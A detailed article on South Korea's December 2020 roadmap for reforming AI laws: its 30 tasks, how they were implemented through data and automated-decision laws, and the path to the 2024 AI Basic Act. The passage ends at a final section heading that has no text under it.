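# South Korea's 2020 Roadmap for Improving AI Laws, Institutions and Regulations

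## How the roadmap was made and what it proposed, 2018 to 2020

The Roadmap for Improving AI Laws, Institutions and Regulations is a plan that the South Korean government adopted on 24 December 2020 to adapt the country's law to artificial intelligence. It lists 30 tasks. Some are narrow, such as a rule letting developers copy copyrighted works to train AI. Others are almost philosophical, such as whether an AI system could have legal rights and duties, as humans and companies do. The Ministry of Science and ICT led the work with the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which supports the prime minister. They finalised the roadmap at a coordination meeting that the prime minister chaired, according to Han's news report of the same day, *Legislation to Establish AI Explanation Rights and Algorithm Transparency*.

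The roadmap was a cabinet-level work plan with no legal force of its own. It created no duties for companies or rights for citizens. To change the law, a ministry still had to draft a bill and get it through the National Assembly, or issue a guideline under powers it already held. The full text is *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), credited to 관계부처 합동 ("the ministries concerned, jointly").

The ministries circulated that text just before the meeting, with a notice that its contents might change, but nothing important seems to have changed. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 법∙제도∙규제 정비 로드맵 발표* (2020), an alert the Seoul law firm published on the day of adoption, has the same headings and main proposals. 張's *2020年12月24日公表された韓国の「人工知能の法・制度・規制整備ロードマップ」* (2021), a partial Japanese translation that cites the ministry's announcement and the adopted text, gives the same 30 tasks, ministries, dates and totals.

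### From an expert survey to a reform group

Legal personhood for machines was already being debated in South Korea by 2018. The European Parliament had suggested an "electronic person" status for robots in a 2017 resolution, and a South Korean lawmaker introduced a bill with a similar idea that July. To learn what specialists thought about such questions, Jang (2018), a researcher at the Korea Legislation Research Institute, invited about 150 scholars, officials, lawyers and people in industry to complete an online questionnaire. Between 11 and 19 October 2018, 53 of them completed it.

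Jang asked each respondent to rank the three most important legal issues of the AI age. Seventeen people, or 32.1%, ranked AI's legal personhood and responsibility first, more than for any other issue. The ministries later reprinted this result in the roadmap and, in the heading above it, called personhood and responsibility the first-ranked issue.

That is a weak and selective basis. When second and third choices are included, liability for accidents caused by malfunctioning AI leads with 52.8%, followed by personhood with 41.5%. Jang asked separately about urgency, where personhood ranked fourth. A majority of 56.6% thought a special legal status for AI was necessary but premature. Jang advised leaving personhood aside for now, writing an ethics charter, and amending existing statutes instead of passing a separate basic law.

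The roadmap mostly followed the survey's priorities, with one exception. Accident liability also topped the combined ranking for urgency (54.7%), but the ministries put it off until 2023 or later. Clearer and looser rules on the use of data, which ranked second for urgency (52.8%), got a deadline in the first half of 2021.

The political push came in late 2019. President Moon Jae-in promised AI developers that October a system of "approve first, regulate later", and the government followed with a National AI Strategy, which Shin & Kim's *정부 전 부처 합동 ‘인공지능(AI) 국가전략’ 발표* (2019) dates to 17 December. Most of its 100 tasks concerned things like chips, data and training. The legal chapter of the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set three jobs for 2020:

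- a roadmap for "negative" regulation, under which everything is lawful unless a list forbids it;
- framework legislation with basic principles for the AI era;
- a task force to reorganise the law field by field.

The strategy also listed the questions that such a task force might face. Several reappeared a year later in the 30 tasks, including legal status for AI, contracts that involve algorithms, AI as author or inventor, and a compulsory emergency stop. A robot tax and court judgments drafted by AI were on the 2019 list but not among the 30 tasks. The general negative list was also dropped, at least as a separate task.

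The task force was formed in 2020 as the AI Legal Reform Group, with 40 experts from universities and the legal profession. The roadmap gives inconsistent start dates of January, March and April. The task force worked in nine groups, covering data, intellectual property, liability, algorithms, finance, platform businesses, labour, medicine, and inclusion and welfare. Between March and September, these groups and the full body met 29 times, surveyed foreign legislation and proposed tasks. The ministry then collected opinions from 20 AI engineers and scientists in universities and companies, and negotiated the final list of tasks with other ministries in November and December.

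There is modest evidence for the ministries' claim that this process involved broad participation and social agreement. The ministries mention academics, lawyers and industry specialists in the group, and 張 adds scholars of the humanities and the philosophy of science. Consumer groups and civil society appear only in the plans for afterwards, when they were to have seats on a council that the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a body directly under the president, was to run.

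### The thirty tasks

The roadmap divided its tasks into 17 on foundations common to all AI (data, algorithms, personhood, liability and ethics) and 13 on particular uses. In the table, H1 and H2 mean the first and second half of a year.

| Field | Task | Responsible bodies | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (7) | Framework act on data | Science and ICT | H1 2021 |
| | Legal basis for data management businesses | Science and ICT; Personal Information Protection Commission | H1 2021 |
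| | Support for data use in industry and small firms | Industry; SMEs and Startups | H1 2021 |
| | Rights against automated decisions | Personal Information Protection Commission | H1 2021 |
| | Copyright exception for data mining | Culture | H1 2021 |
| | Review of rules on combining and pseudonymising data | Personal Information Protection Commission | H2 2021 |
| | Rules on data monopolies and misuse | Intellectual Property Office; Fair Trade Commission | H2 2022 |
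| Algorithms (3) | Self-regulation of algorithms | Science and ICT | From H2 2021 |
| | Disclosure standards that protect trade secrets | Science and ICT; Fair Trade Commission | H2 2021 |
| | Fair and transparent platform algorithms | Fair Trade Commission; Science and ICT | H1 2021 |
| Personhood (2) | Rights in works made by AI | Culture; Intellectual Property Office | From 2021 |
| | Legal personhood for AI | Justice; Science and ICT | From 2023 |
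| Liability (3) | Validity of contracts made by AI | Science and ICT; Justice | From 2023 |
| | Compensation for harm caused by AI | Justice; Fair Trade Commission | From 2023 |
| | New sanctions for crimes involving AI | Science and ICT | From 2023 |
| Ethics (2) | AI Ethics Standards | Science and ICT | December 2020 |
| | Curriculum for AI ethics | Science and ICT; Education | H2 2021 |
| Medicine (2) | International standard for AI medical devices | Food and Drug Safety | H1 2022 |
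| | Health insurance cover for AI-assisted care | Health and Welfare | From 2023 |
| Finance (2) | Shared data for detecting fraud | Financial Services Commission | H1 2021 |
| | Safer payment and authentication | Science and ICT; Financial Services Commission | H1 2021 |
| Administration (3) | Legal basis for automated official decisions | Government Legislation | H2 2021 |
| | Remedies against such decisions | Government Legislation; Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission | H1 2022 |
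| | Transparency of such decisions | Government Legislation | From 2023 |
| Employment (2) | Wider employment insurance | Employment and Labour; Economy and Finance | H1 2021 |
| | Protection of platform workers; future workplace safety | Employment and Labour | From 2023 |
| Inclusion and welfare (4) | Digital inclusion act | Science and ICT | H2 2021 |
| | Technical standards for high-risk AI | Science and ICT | H2 2022 |
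| | AI support in adult guardianship | Justice; Science and ICT; Health and Welfare | From 2023 |
| | Insurance for accidents involving AI | Land and Transport; Oceans and Fisheries | From 2023 |

Transport has a heading in the roadmap but no numbered task. The government had already published a separate roadmap for self-driving cars in November 2018, with 30 regulatory changes, and planned another for autonomous ships in 2021. However, the AI roadmap's own 30 tasks include insurance for accidents involving self-driving cars and autonomous ships, listed under welfare.

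A few dates in the table are uncertain because the roadmap is inconsistent. Its summary puts the two finance tasks in the second half of 2021, while the task list and the detailed chapter put them in the first half. For platform workers, who find jobs through apps and websites, the task list gives 2023, but the detailed chapter schedules only new workplace safety rules for that year and has the labour ministry considering a protection law in 2021.

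The timetable was also front-loaded, with nine tasks due by the end of June 2021, most of which required new or amended statutes. Yet the roadmap gave the lead ministries until the second quarter of 2021 to write a plan for each task. The presidential committee would then review the plans, and drafting would begin in the third quarter. The two schedules were compatible only where a ministry already had a bill. Another nine tasks had a starting year, 2023, but no deadline. For most of these, the roadmap promised only to "review" a change in the law, which a ministry could do without changing anything.

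### Thirty-eight measures

Some tasks needed more than one legal change, so the roadmap's tasks add up to 38 measures: 28 concern statutes and regulations, 6 are guidelines, and 4 are changes in how existing schemes operate. The ministries classed 26 of the measures as short-term, for 2021 and 2022, and 12 as long-term, from 2023. They were to work together to push the short-term measures through quickly, and to wait for public debate before acting on the long-term ones.

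The ministries also sorted the 30 tasks by purpose, with 18 meant to promote industry and the use of AI and 12 meant to prevent harm. They gave only examples of each group, listing legal personhood for AI in the first and the ethics standards and fair algorithms in the second.

| | Promoting industry and use | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 12 |
| Measures | 21 | 17 |
| Statutes and regulations | 19 | 9 |
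| Guidelines | 2 | 4 |
| Changes in practice | 0 | 4 |
| Short-term | 11 | 15 |
| Long-term | 10 | 2 |

The roadmap scheduled its measures against harm sooner than its measures to promote industry, but relied less on legislation for them. Nearly half of the measures against harm involved no legislation, compared with 2 of the 21 for industry.

### Guidelines before law

The roadmap begins with four principles. Law should be pre-emptive, closing the gap between fast-moving technology and old rules before it causes problems. It should be comprehensive, which here means keeping in step with discussions abroad while suiting Korean conditions. It should be market-friendly and respect the autonomy of private companies. And it should rest on social agreement, so that the benefits of AI reach everyone.

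The third principle most influenced the tasks on algorithms and ethics. The ministries wanted to start with non-binding standards and self-regulation, with companies checking their own systems under guidelines, even to deal with bias, invasion of privacy and misuse. This was mainly because they thought direct regulation would discourage the development of algorithms and so reduce the benefits of AI. They also worried that a right to explanations might force companies to expose trade secrets. For ethics, they added that the technology kept changing and that researchers needed freedom. Kang Dohyun, an AI policy official at the Ministry of Science and ICT, told Han that his ministry would start with voluntary guidelines, and that legislation would follow if other ministries thought it necessary.

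The ministries treated bias and opacity as obstacles to growth, since people who distrust AI will not use it. But that argument makes transparency a means to adoption, and it offers little reason to correct an unfair system that is also popular. The ministries also asserted that binding rules slow AI development, but cited no evidence that this had happened anywhere. Despite their preference for non-binding rules, they planned to add the rights to demand an explanation of an automated decision and to object to it to the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's general data protection law.

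The roadmap cited foreign precedents for both restraint and intervention. It described the US government as wary of overreach. Draft White House guidance from January 2020 told federal agencies to weigh the effect of any rule on innovation and to regulate only where benefits exceeded costs. The roadmap also noted that the United States was pursuing its largest technology companies, with an antitrust suit against Google and a congressional report on monopoly power. It presented the European Union as the leader on law and ethics. The EU's White Paper of February 2020 proposed human oversight, disclosure and advance conformity checks for "high-risk" AI. The roadmap described China as combining heavy state support for the industry with export controls on technologies such as speech recognition and content recommendation.

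The Korean plan adopted the American reluctance to regulate as its general rule and made an exception for high-risk fields, an idea it took from Europe. It named selective regulation of those fields as an example of reform in line with world trends. Even for systems closely tied to people's lives and safety, the Ministry of Science and ICT was withholding the binding technical standards that the law already let it set, because it judged the technology and the market too immature.

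### One task done, and a law not on the list

One of the 30 tasks, setting AI ethics standards, was already complete when the government adopted the roadmap. The day before, on 23 December 2020, the Ministry of Science and ICT (과기정통부) and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a policy research body, had presented the AI Ethics Standards to a full session of the presidential committee. The standards set out three principles and ten requirements under the aim of "humanity", for government, public bodies, companies and users to follow at every stage from development to use (과기정통부, 2020). The drafters had compared 25 sets of ethical principles from South Korea and abroad. Public consultation was brief, as the ministry published a draft on 27 November, held a hearing on 7 December and had the final version ready by 23 December. The ministries deliberately made the standards non-binding.

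None of the roadmap's 30 tasks was to create a general law on AI, so the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which has been in force since 22 January 2026, does not come directly from the list. In 2020 the ministries considered that South Korea already had its basic law for the AI age, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a general digital-policy law that had taken effect on 10 December, two weeks before the roadmap. This was probably the framework legislation promised in the 2019 strategy, which already used the term "intelligent informatization" when outlining that legislation. Under the roadmap, a second AI Legal Reform Group was to revise the list and look for new tasks, and the ministry could seek to amend the Framework Act from 2023 if companies' own checks on their algorithms proved insufficient.

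## Laws on data, automated decisions and public services, 2021 to 2024

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the second AI Legal Reform Group on 19 March 2021, about three months before the roadmap's first nine tasks fell due. Its main job was to help the ministries carry them out. Koo reported in *Accelerating AI Legislation Reforms* that the group had 30 members, including legal scholars and AI specialists, and three subcommittees for short-term, longer-term and new tasks. Each subcommittee was to form working groups of officials, public research bodies and outside practitioners.

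Progress on the promised laws was uneven. One took effect four days after the group's launch because its bill had been before the National Assembly since July 2020, while another did not pass until December 2024.

### Rights against automated decisions

In 2020, South Koreans could demand an explanation of an automated decision only if it concerned their credit score. In the roadmap, the government promised rights to an explanation and to object in every field, through an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act by June 2021. The amendment, which added Article 37-2, became law on 14 March 2023. A year later, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, announced that the cabinet had approved the detailed rules and that the new rights would apply from 15 March 2024 (Asia Economy, *Building Privacy Protection Safeguards in AI Development*), two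 years and eight months after the roadmap's deadline.

The government itself proposed the article, in the statute that the roadmap had named, so this is one of the closer matches between a roadmap task and a law. But the drafters also borrowed heavily from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. South Korea had practical reasons to keep its law close to the EU's, since the EU allows personal data to flow freely only to countries whose protection it considers adequate.

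Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* translates Article 37-2 as covering decisions that an organisation makes by processing personal data with "a completely automated system", including one that uses AI. Under the commission's test, a decision is not completely automated if a person took a "substantial and meaningful" part in it. A manager who signs off the system's results without really considering them would not meet that test. The article excludes automated decisions by public authorities, which come under a separate law.

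The right to an explanation is the broadest of the new rights, because it applies to any fully automated decision about a person. The organisation must give the result, the main types of personal data it used, the main criteria and how the data affected them, and the steps in the process. If the decision has no significant effect on the person's rights or duties, the organisation can instead point to general information about its system. A person can also submit comments or further data and ask for a review. The organisation must consider whether to take the comments or data into account and report the outcome.

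The right to refuse a decision is much narrower, since it requires a significant effect on the person's rights or duties. The commission's guidance lists five things to consider:

- whether the decision concerns life, physical safety or fundamental rights;
- whether it takes away a right or makes it impossible to use;
- whether it imposes a duty that the person could hardly accept;
- whether the restriction continues over time;
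- whether the person could avoid the effect or return to their earlier position.

If the refusal is valid, the organisation must drop the decision or have a person redo it, unless it has a compelling reason not to.

A person also cannot refuse an automated decision that rests on their consent, a statute or a contract with them. For consent and contracts, this exception applies only if the organisation made it clear beforehand that a machine would decide, according to Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법 시행령」 개정안 국무회의 의결* (2024), a client alert on the final rules. In all three cases, the person can still ask for an explanation or a review.

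Organisations have 30 days to respond and can extend this twice, by up to 30 days each time. They can refuse a request on justifiable grounds, for instance if granting it would unfairly harm someone else's life, body or property, but they must give their reasons in writing. They must also publish, usually on their website, that they use automated decisions, for what purpose, with what main types of data, and how people can exercise their rights. For credit scores, the older rules in the Credit Information Act take precedence, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*.

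This goes further than the roadmap promised in one respect, because a successful refusal can force a human to look at the case again. But South Korean law allows fully automated decisions with significant effects unless the person objects, whereas European regulators treat Article 22 of the EU's GDPR as a general ban on them, subject to exceptions. South Koreans therefore have to object themselves, and they may not know that a machine made the decision, or that they once agreed to it. In figures the commission published in 2023, 62.2% of the public did not read privacy notices in detail.

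Experience with credit scores also suggests that few people will use the new rights. The National Assembly Research Service counted 36,224 requests to credit bureaus for explanations between 2018 and mid-2022, compared with about 3.8 million individual enquiries about credit scores. That is less than 1%, even though a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan. Some people may have had no reason to ask, so the figure does not measure how many wanted an explanation and failed to get one.

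### A rejected job applicant

Hiring is a good test of the article because many South Korean employers already use AI for it. The Human Resources Development Service of Korea reported in 2023 that 62% of companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment and that 20% relied on AI alone to screen documents.

Suppose a company asks applicants to record answers for an AI interview, and its system automatically rejects everyone who scores below a set score. Human interviewers meet only those who pass. A rejected applicant wants to challenge the result.

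An applicant rejected after an AI interview first has to show that the decision was fully automated. Under the commission's guidance, it counts as fully automated if she went through only the AI interview before being rejected, even if people make the later decisions about other candidates. But the statute refers to a completely automated system, and a court, which does not have to follow the guidance, could treat the whole hiring process as one system that includes humans.

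To refuse the result, she also has to show that it significantly affects her rights or duties. The company might reply that she had no right to the job and lost only an opportunity. She could answer that exclusion from work affects her fundamental rights and that she cannot easily undo the rejection, but it is unclear who would win.

If the company clearly told the applicant on the application form that a machine would decide, and she agreed, she cannot refuse the result. If it did not, and no other exception applies, the company must set the score aside or have a person assess her again. It does not have to hire her, and the human assessor may well reach the same conclusion.

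If the decision was fully automated, she can ask for an explanation, whatever the form contained. The company would have to tell her, for example, which criteria mattered most, that it used her recorded answers, and how the system turned them into a score. If the recording had failed halfway through, she could point this out and ask for a review.

Many applicants can therefore count on an explanation at most, though the early publicity suggested more. When the commission published its draft rules, Daum's *Job applicants may legally reject AI interviews next year* (2023) reported that applicants would be able to reject an unfair result or demand an interview without AI. By the following May, the commission was planning guidelines on employers' duty to give rejected applicants an adequate explanation and hoped to publish them by 7 June, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to set up guidelines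 for responsible AI use in hiring* (2024).

Companies had started adapting before then. JOBDA's *업그레이드리포트* (2024), a software change list from a supplier of AI hiring tests, describes new wording on automated decisions for employers' privacy policies and consent forms. The supplier also let employers include test results in rejection emails. Both changes give applicants useful information, but the new wording includes a statement that employers need not explain decisions in which a person took part. Applicants can also lose their right to refuse an automated decision by agreeing to a consent form that properly informs them.

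The commission issued its full guide to the new rights on 26 September 2024, more than six months after they took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Guide on data subject's rights concerning automated decision making*. A formal notice from the same month sets out when a decision counts as automated, when its effect is significant and when an organisation can limit the right to refuse.

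### Data laws

The roadmap's data tasks led to the most legislation, though most of it came late. The table omits the copyright exception for data mining, which developed separately.

| Promise | Due | Legal change | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework act on data | H1 2021 | Data Industry Act | October 2021 | April 2022 |
| Support for industrial data | H1 2021 | Industrial Digital Transformation Promotion Act | January 2022 | July 2022 |
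| Support for data in small manufacturers | H1 2021 | Act on smart manufacturing in small and medium-sized firms | January 2023 | July 2023 |
| Legal basis for data management businesses | H1 2021 | Amended Personal Information Protection Act | March 2023 | March 2025 |
| Rule against misuse of data | H2 2022 | Amended Unfair Competition Prevention Act | December 2021 | April 2022 |
| Guidelines on platforms' data power | H1 2021 | Fair Trade Commission guidelines | January 2023 | January 2023 |

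The Framework Act on the Promotion of Data Industry and Data Use (the Data Industry Act) fills the gap that the ministries had identified in 2020. Existing statutes covered personal data and data held by public bodies, but much private data had no general rules. The act defines data, the people who produce it and the businesses that trade in it, and provides for standard contracts, professional data brokers and a system for valuing data. These provisions largely follow the roadmap's proposals, but the bill reached the Assembly in December 2020, before the government adopted the roadmap later that month. The roadmap therefore adopted and scheduled an existing project.

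The Industrial Digital Transformation Promotion Act covers data that companies generate in making and selling things, such as readings from factory machines. Companies had been unsure who could use such data, especially when several had helped produce it. Under the act, whoever generates industrial data through substantial investment and effort has the right to use and profit from it. The law on smart manufacturing, which came about 18 months late, gave a legal basis to government support for smart factories and for the use of manufacturing data in smaller firms.

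The task on data management businesses, which gather a person's data from different organisations and manage it in one place, took longer still. In 2020 the law allowed them only for credit data. The 2023 amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act gave people a general right to have their data sent to themselves or to another organisation, and created a licensing system for specialised intermediaries. The government completed the detailed rules in February 2025. They apply first to data held by health, telecommunications and energy providers. Only intermediaries in a special category can receive health data, and each licence lasts three years.

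The rule against misuse of data arrived ahead of schedule. The amended Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects data that a business accumulates and manages electronically in substantial amounts and supplies to particular customers. It excludes data kept secret, which trade secret law already protected. A competitor breaks the law if it obtains protected data by theft, deception or unauthorised access, or if it gets round technical protection. The business can ask a court for an injunction and damages. The rule uses the definition of data in the Data Industry Act, and both took effect on 20 April 2022.

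The same roadmap task covered data monopolies. A platform that collects data from millions of users may gain an advantage that no newcomer can match, so the ministries wanted the Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, to consider control of data when judging a platform's market power. The commission's guidelines include this factor, but they explain how it applies existing competition law and do not create new offences. The commission published them about 18 months after the date given in the roadmap's detailed chapter.

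The roadmap gave the Personal Information Protection Commission until the end of 2021 to review the rules on pseudonymised data, which no longer identifies people without additional information, and on combining such data from different organisations. This added little to the commission's existing duties, because it already had to carry out a yearly review of the rules for appointing the agencies that combine data.

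The roadmap lists the 2020 amendments to three privacy laws and the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization as earlier achievements. The privacy amendments took effect in August 2020, more than four months before the roadmap. However, *Korea is leading an exemplary AI transition. Here's how*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes these reforms as part of the roadmap.

The new statutes also left AI developers unsure when they could use personal data without consent. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI* (2025) found that this was developers' biggest difficulty. In July 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission issued guidance that allows developers to train AI on publicly available personal data if their legitimate interests clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned.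 The guidance does not settle what companies can do with data they collected from their own customers for other purposes.

By the end of 2025, lawmakers had proposed a further exception that would let developers use lawfully collected personal data in its original form, without new consent, if the commission approved and the developers took strict security measures. A separate bill would amend the Data Industry Act to add contracts, quality standards and valuation methods designed for AI training data. This bill suggests that the 2021 act was better suited to a general data market than to AI training, even though the roadmap had emphasized training.

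### Automated decisions by public authorities

The General Act on Public Administration took effect on 23 March 2021, ahead of the roadmap's target of the second half of that year. The relevant ministries noted that the bill dated from July 2020, so the roadmap was not the reason it took effect early. The act sets common rules for official decisions, and Article 20 covers decisions that a machine makes without human involvement.

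Before Article 20, an authority needed a specific law to automate a decision, and few such laws existed. The roadmap named immigration control and the kiosks that issue official documents as the main examples. Article 20 recognises automated decisions in general, including decisions by AI, but an authority still needs a statute that allows automation in its own field. The roadmap suggested traffic penalties and local taxes as possible fields.

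Article 20 also bars full automation where the authority has discretion. If the law fixes the rate of a local tax and the facts are clear, the official has no discretion, so a statute can allow a fully automated system to calculate the tax. Deciding how long to suspend a restaurant's licence usually requires an official to consider how serious the offence was and how the suspension would affect the owner, so Article 20 bars a fully automated system from making that decision, however accurate the system is.

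The drafters drew on a 2017 provision in German administrative law, but that provision refers to a fully automated decision, while Article 20 refers to a fully automated system. The Ministry of Government Legislation does not count partly automated systems as fully automated. An official could therefore follow an AI recommendation in a discretionary case without breaching the bar, even if they rarely questioned the recommendations. In its commentary, the ministry accepts that the article could be improved.

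People affected by these decisions cannot use the rights to an explanation or refusal in Article 37-2, because that article excludes such decisions. They have to rely on administrative law. The General Act lets people object to decisions, including automated ones, with the authority that made them, but this provision took effect only in March 2023. The roadmap also included a plan to amend the Administrative Appeals Act in the first half of 2022 so that people could appeal against automated decisions to a separate body.

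The ministries saw compensation as less of a problem. As they read the existing State Compensation Act, the use of AI would make no difference to a claim if an official had acted unlawfully. If no official was at fault, they thought the victim could still be compensated by treating the AI system as a public facility, the category that covers defective roads and bridges.

The ministries left the harder question of how an automated procedure should deal with someone in unusual circumstances until 2023 or later. Officials normally have to hear a person's side before making certain decisions against them. A machine that decides instantly may leave no time for this, so the ministries planned guidance on what should replace the hearing. An objection afterwards is a weaker safeguard because the person has to discover the mistake and act on it while the decision may already be causing harm.

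### Medicine, finance, work and digital inclusion

The roadmap's remaining tasks in this group ranged from technical definitions to the social safety net.

| Task | Promise | Due | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical devices | Lead work on an international guideline | H1 2022 | International forum of regulators published common terms and definitions | May 2022 |
| Payment and authentication | Operate a scheme to assess digital signature providers | H1 2021 | Government had already issued the scheme's standard | 10 December 2020 |
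| Employment insurance | Extend cover beyond ordinary employees | H1 2021 | Cover began for some dependent contractors, then some platform workers | July 2021 and January 2022 |
| Platform workers | Consider a protection law | 2021 | Bill lapsed at the end of the Assembly's term | May 2024 |
| Digital inclusion | Pass a digital inclusion act | H2 2021 | Assembly passed the Digital Inclusion Act | 26 December 2024 |

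The medical-device guideline was on time but narrower than planned. The ministries had wanted common definitions, a clear scope and criteria for countries to recognise each other's approvals. The 2022 document covers terms and definitions, which regulators need before they can agree on anything else, but South Korean manufacturers still have to seek approval abroad.

Health insurance was harder to address because changing the rules would not have been enough. A December 2019 guideline already set out how AI tools for medical imaging could qualify for payment. The ministries thought many tools might not offer enough extra benefit to justify a separate fee, and that their developers would struggle to obtain clinical results that proved otherwise. They therefore planned to reassess tools already in use before considering wider coverage from 2023.

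In finance, the main obstacle was access to data. Banks used AI to spot suspicious transactions, but they did not share information easily, so each could train its system mostly on its own cases. The ministries proposed amending the Electronic Financial Transactions Act and the law on refunds for victims of telecommunications fraud to give banks a legal basis for sharing. They also considered security standards for fingerprints, faces and other biometric data, because criminals could use deepfakes to get past identity checks.

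Progress on the employment tasks depended heavily on work that was already under way. The Assembly had approved the first extension of employment insurance in December 2020, before the roadmap, so the government had only to write the detailed rules. The extension covered people such as insurance agents and home tutors, who work for a business without being its employees. Some delivery riders and drivers who found work through platforms gained cover six months after them. The Assembly had not passed a general law for platform workers before the roadmap. Such a law also raised a more basic problem, because South Korean labour law mainly protects people who work under an employer's direction, and many platform workers do not clearly fit that description.

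The digital inclusion law was delayed longer than any other law promised for 2021. The ministries wanted to prevent people from falling behind, as well as help those who already had, with local training centres, tests of digital skills and a committee of officials and outside experts. The Assembly passed the Digital Inclusion Act on 26 December 2024. It became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Yang, a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, points out in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that the AI Basic Act became law and took effect on the same dates. Yang also notes that the inclusion act does not use the term "artificial intelligence" and refers instead to "intelligent information technology", the language of the 2020 framework act.

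## From voluntary algorithm rules to the AI Basic Act, 2021 to 2026

The roadmap's three tasks on algorithms relied mostly on companies to check themselves. To deal with bias and errors, the Ministry of Science and ICT planned to recommend internal audits and, if necessary, publish guidelines on testing. With the Fair Trade Commission, it would also set out when an algorithm counts as a trade secret and how much companies should disclose about the rest. Online platforms were to explain how they rank results, but not reveal the algorithm itself. The ministries had in mind a 2020 case in which the commission fined a platform for favouring its own products in shopping searches.

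The task on high-risk AI was stricter. It concerned binding technical standards that the ministry had not yet issued under Article 21 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The roadmap promised them by the end of 2022 and said they might require, for example, an emergency stop switch and a record of who had accessed the system.

In May 2021 the government returned to all four tasks in a strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략*, also credited to 관계부처 합동. The strategy scheduled drafts and consultations for the audit guideline, the disclosure standards and the high-risk standards, but set no dates for final versions. It is unclear whether the ministries finished the guideline or the disclosure standards. For platforms, the strategy relied on a fairness bill, but the Assembly had not passed such a law when its term ended in May 2024.

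The high-risk standards probably did not appear either. Article 60 of the same act separately lets the ministry set minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdowns and access logs. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by two digital rights groups, found that the ministry had apparently not issued them.

### A chatbot and a European proposal

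The startup Scatter Lab released a chatbot called Lee Luda in December 2020, the same month the government adopted the roadmap. It suspended the service about a month later. The chatbot had made hateful remarks about sexual minorities, some users had had sexually abusive conversations with it, and the company faced questions about whether it had violated people's privacy when it collected the training data.

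The affair exposed a weakness in self-regulation. The 2021 strategy described Scatter Lab as a specialist AI company with 5 billion won in investment from SoftBank, and used it as an example of how hard it is for small companies to write and follow their own ethical principles. The strategy also included a December 2020 survey by a youth network in Seoul, in which respondents said that AI needed regulation to develop safely and that regulation did not hold the technology back. The survey measured only opinion, but its results conflicted with the roadmap's case for self-regulation.

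The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, about three weeks before the strategy came out. The proposal imposed duties on providers of "high-risk" AI in eight fields, including employment, education and law enforcement. The South Korean ministries planned their own high-risk category and wanted to make companies tell people in advance that a service used high-risk AI. Over the longer term, they would study whether to give people rights to refuse it, object or receive an explanation. They also planned to assess AI's effects on society, starting with public services such as traffic systems.

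The ministries would put the high-risk rules into law by either amending existing statutes or proposing a new one. The roadmap had considered only amending the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, so this was a step towards a separate law on AI. The ministries still wanted to avoid undermining companies' autonomy and preferred voluntary certification by industry associations for most products.

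### Nineteen bills become one

Lawmakers had started work on AI law before the ministries did. When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced the AI Basic Act's passage, it traced the law to a bill from July 2020, five months before the roadmap, and did not mention the roadmap.

Several more bills followed. On 14 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee approved a combined text. It included the principle "permit first, regulate later", which echoed President Moon's 2019 promise. Companies would generally be free to develop and release AI, and the authorities would step in later if problems arose.

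Chang and colleagues argue that the subcommittee rushed the bill through with little debate about the risks. Their organisations campaigned against the bill, but they base this criticism on the meeting's minutes. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that the Assembly drop the principle and add safeguards against discrimination and human rights violations, including impact assessments.

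That same month, the Ministry of Science and ICT convened a fourth AI Legal Reform Group to produce a "Roadmap 2.0". It is unclear whether the ministry ever published one. The general law cannot have originated with this group, because the subcommittee had approved the law's text six months earlier.

The ministry later agreed to remove "permit first, regulate later", but the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly quickly introduced similar bills, and the committee merged 19 of them. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The committee held a public hearing in September and approved the merged bill on 26 November.

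The full National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, during the political crisis that followed President Yoon Suk-yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment. The parties agreed that the AI industry needed more support and did not fight over the law.

### What the Act requires

Much of the Act concerns government support for research, training data, data centres, start-ups and skilled workers. Yang describes it as a mixture of the European emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on industry, with more weight on industry. The main duties for companies are in Articles 31 to 36:

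- **Transparency (Article 31).** Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI. They must also label generated content and clearly disclose realistic fakes.
- **Safety (Article 32).** If the computing power used to train a system exceeds a threshold set by decree, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry.
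- **High-impact AI (Articles 33 and 34).** Companies must check whether their system falls into this category, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it does, they must manage its risks, prepare explanations of its results, protect users, keep it under human supervision and document these measures.
- **Impact assessment (Article 35).** Companies offering products or services that use high-impact AI must "endeavour" to have its effects on basic rights assessed beforehand. Public bodies must give preference to products that have undergone an assessment.
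- **Foreign companies (Article 36).** Those above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and the ministry cannot impose a fine directly for every breach. For example, it can directly fine a company that runs an image generator without telling users beforehand that the service uses AI. If the company gives that notice but does not label the images, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The same applies to breaches of the safety and high-impact duties.

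### How much came from the roadmap

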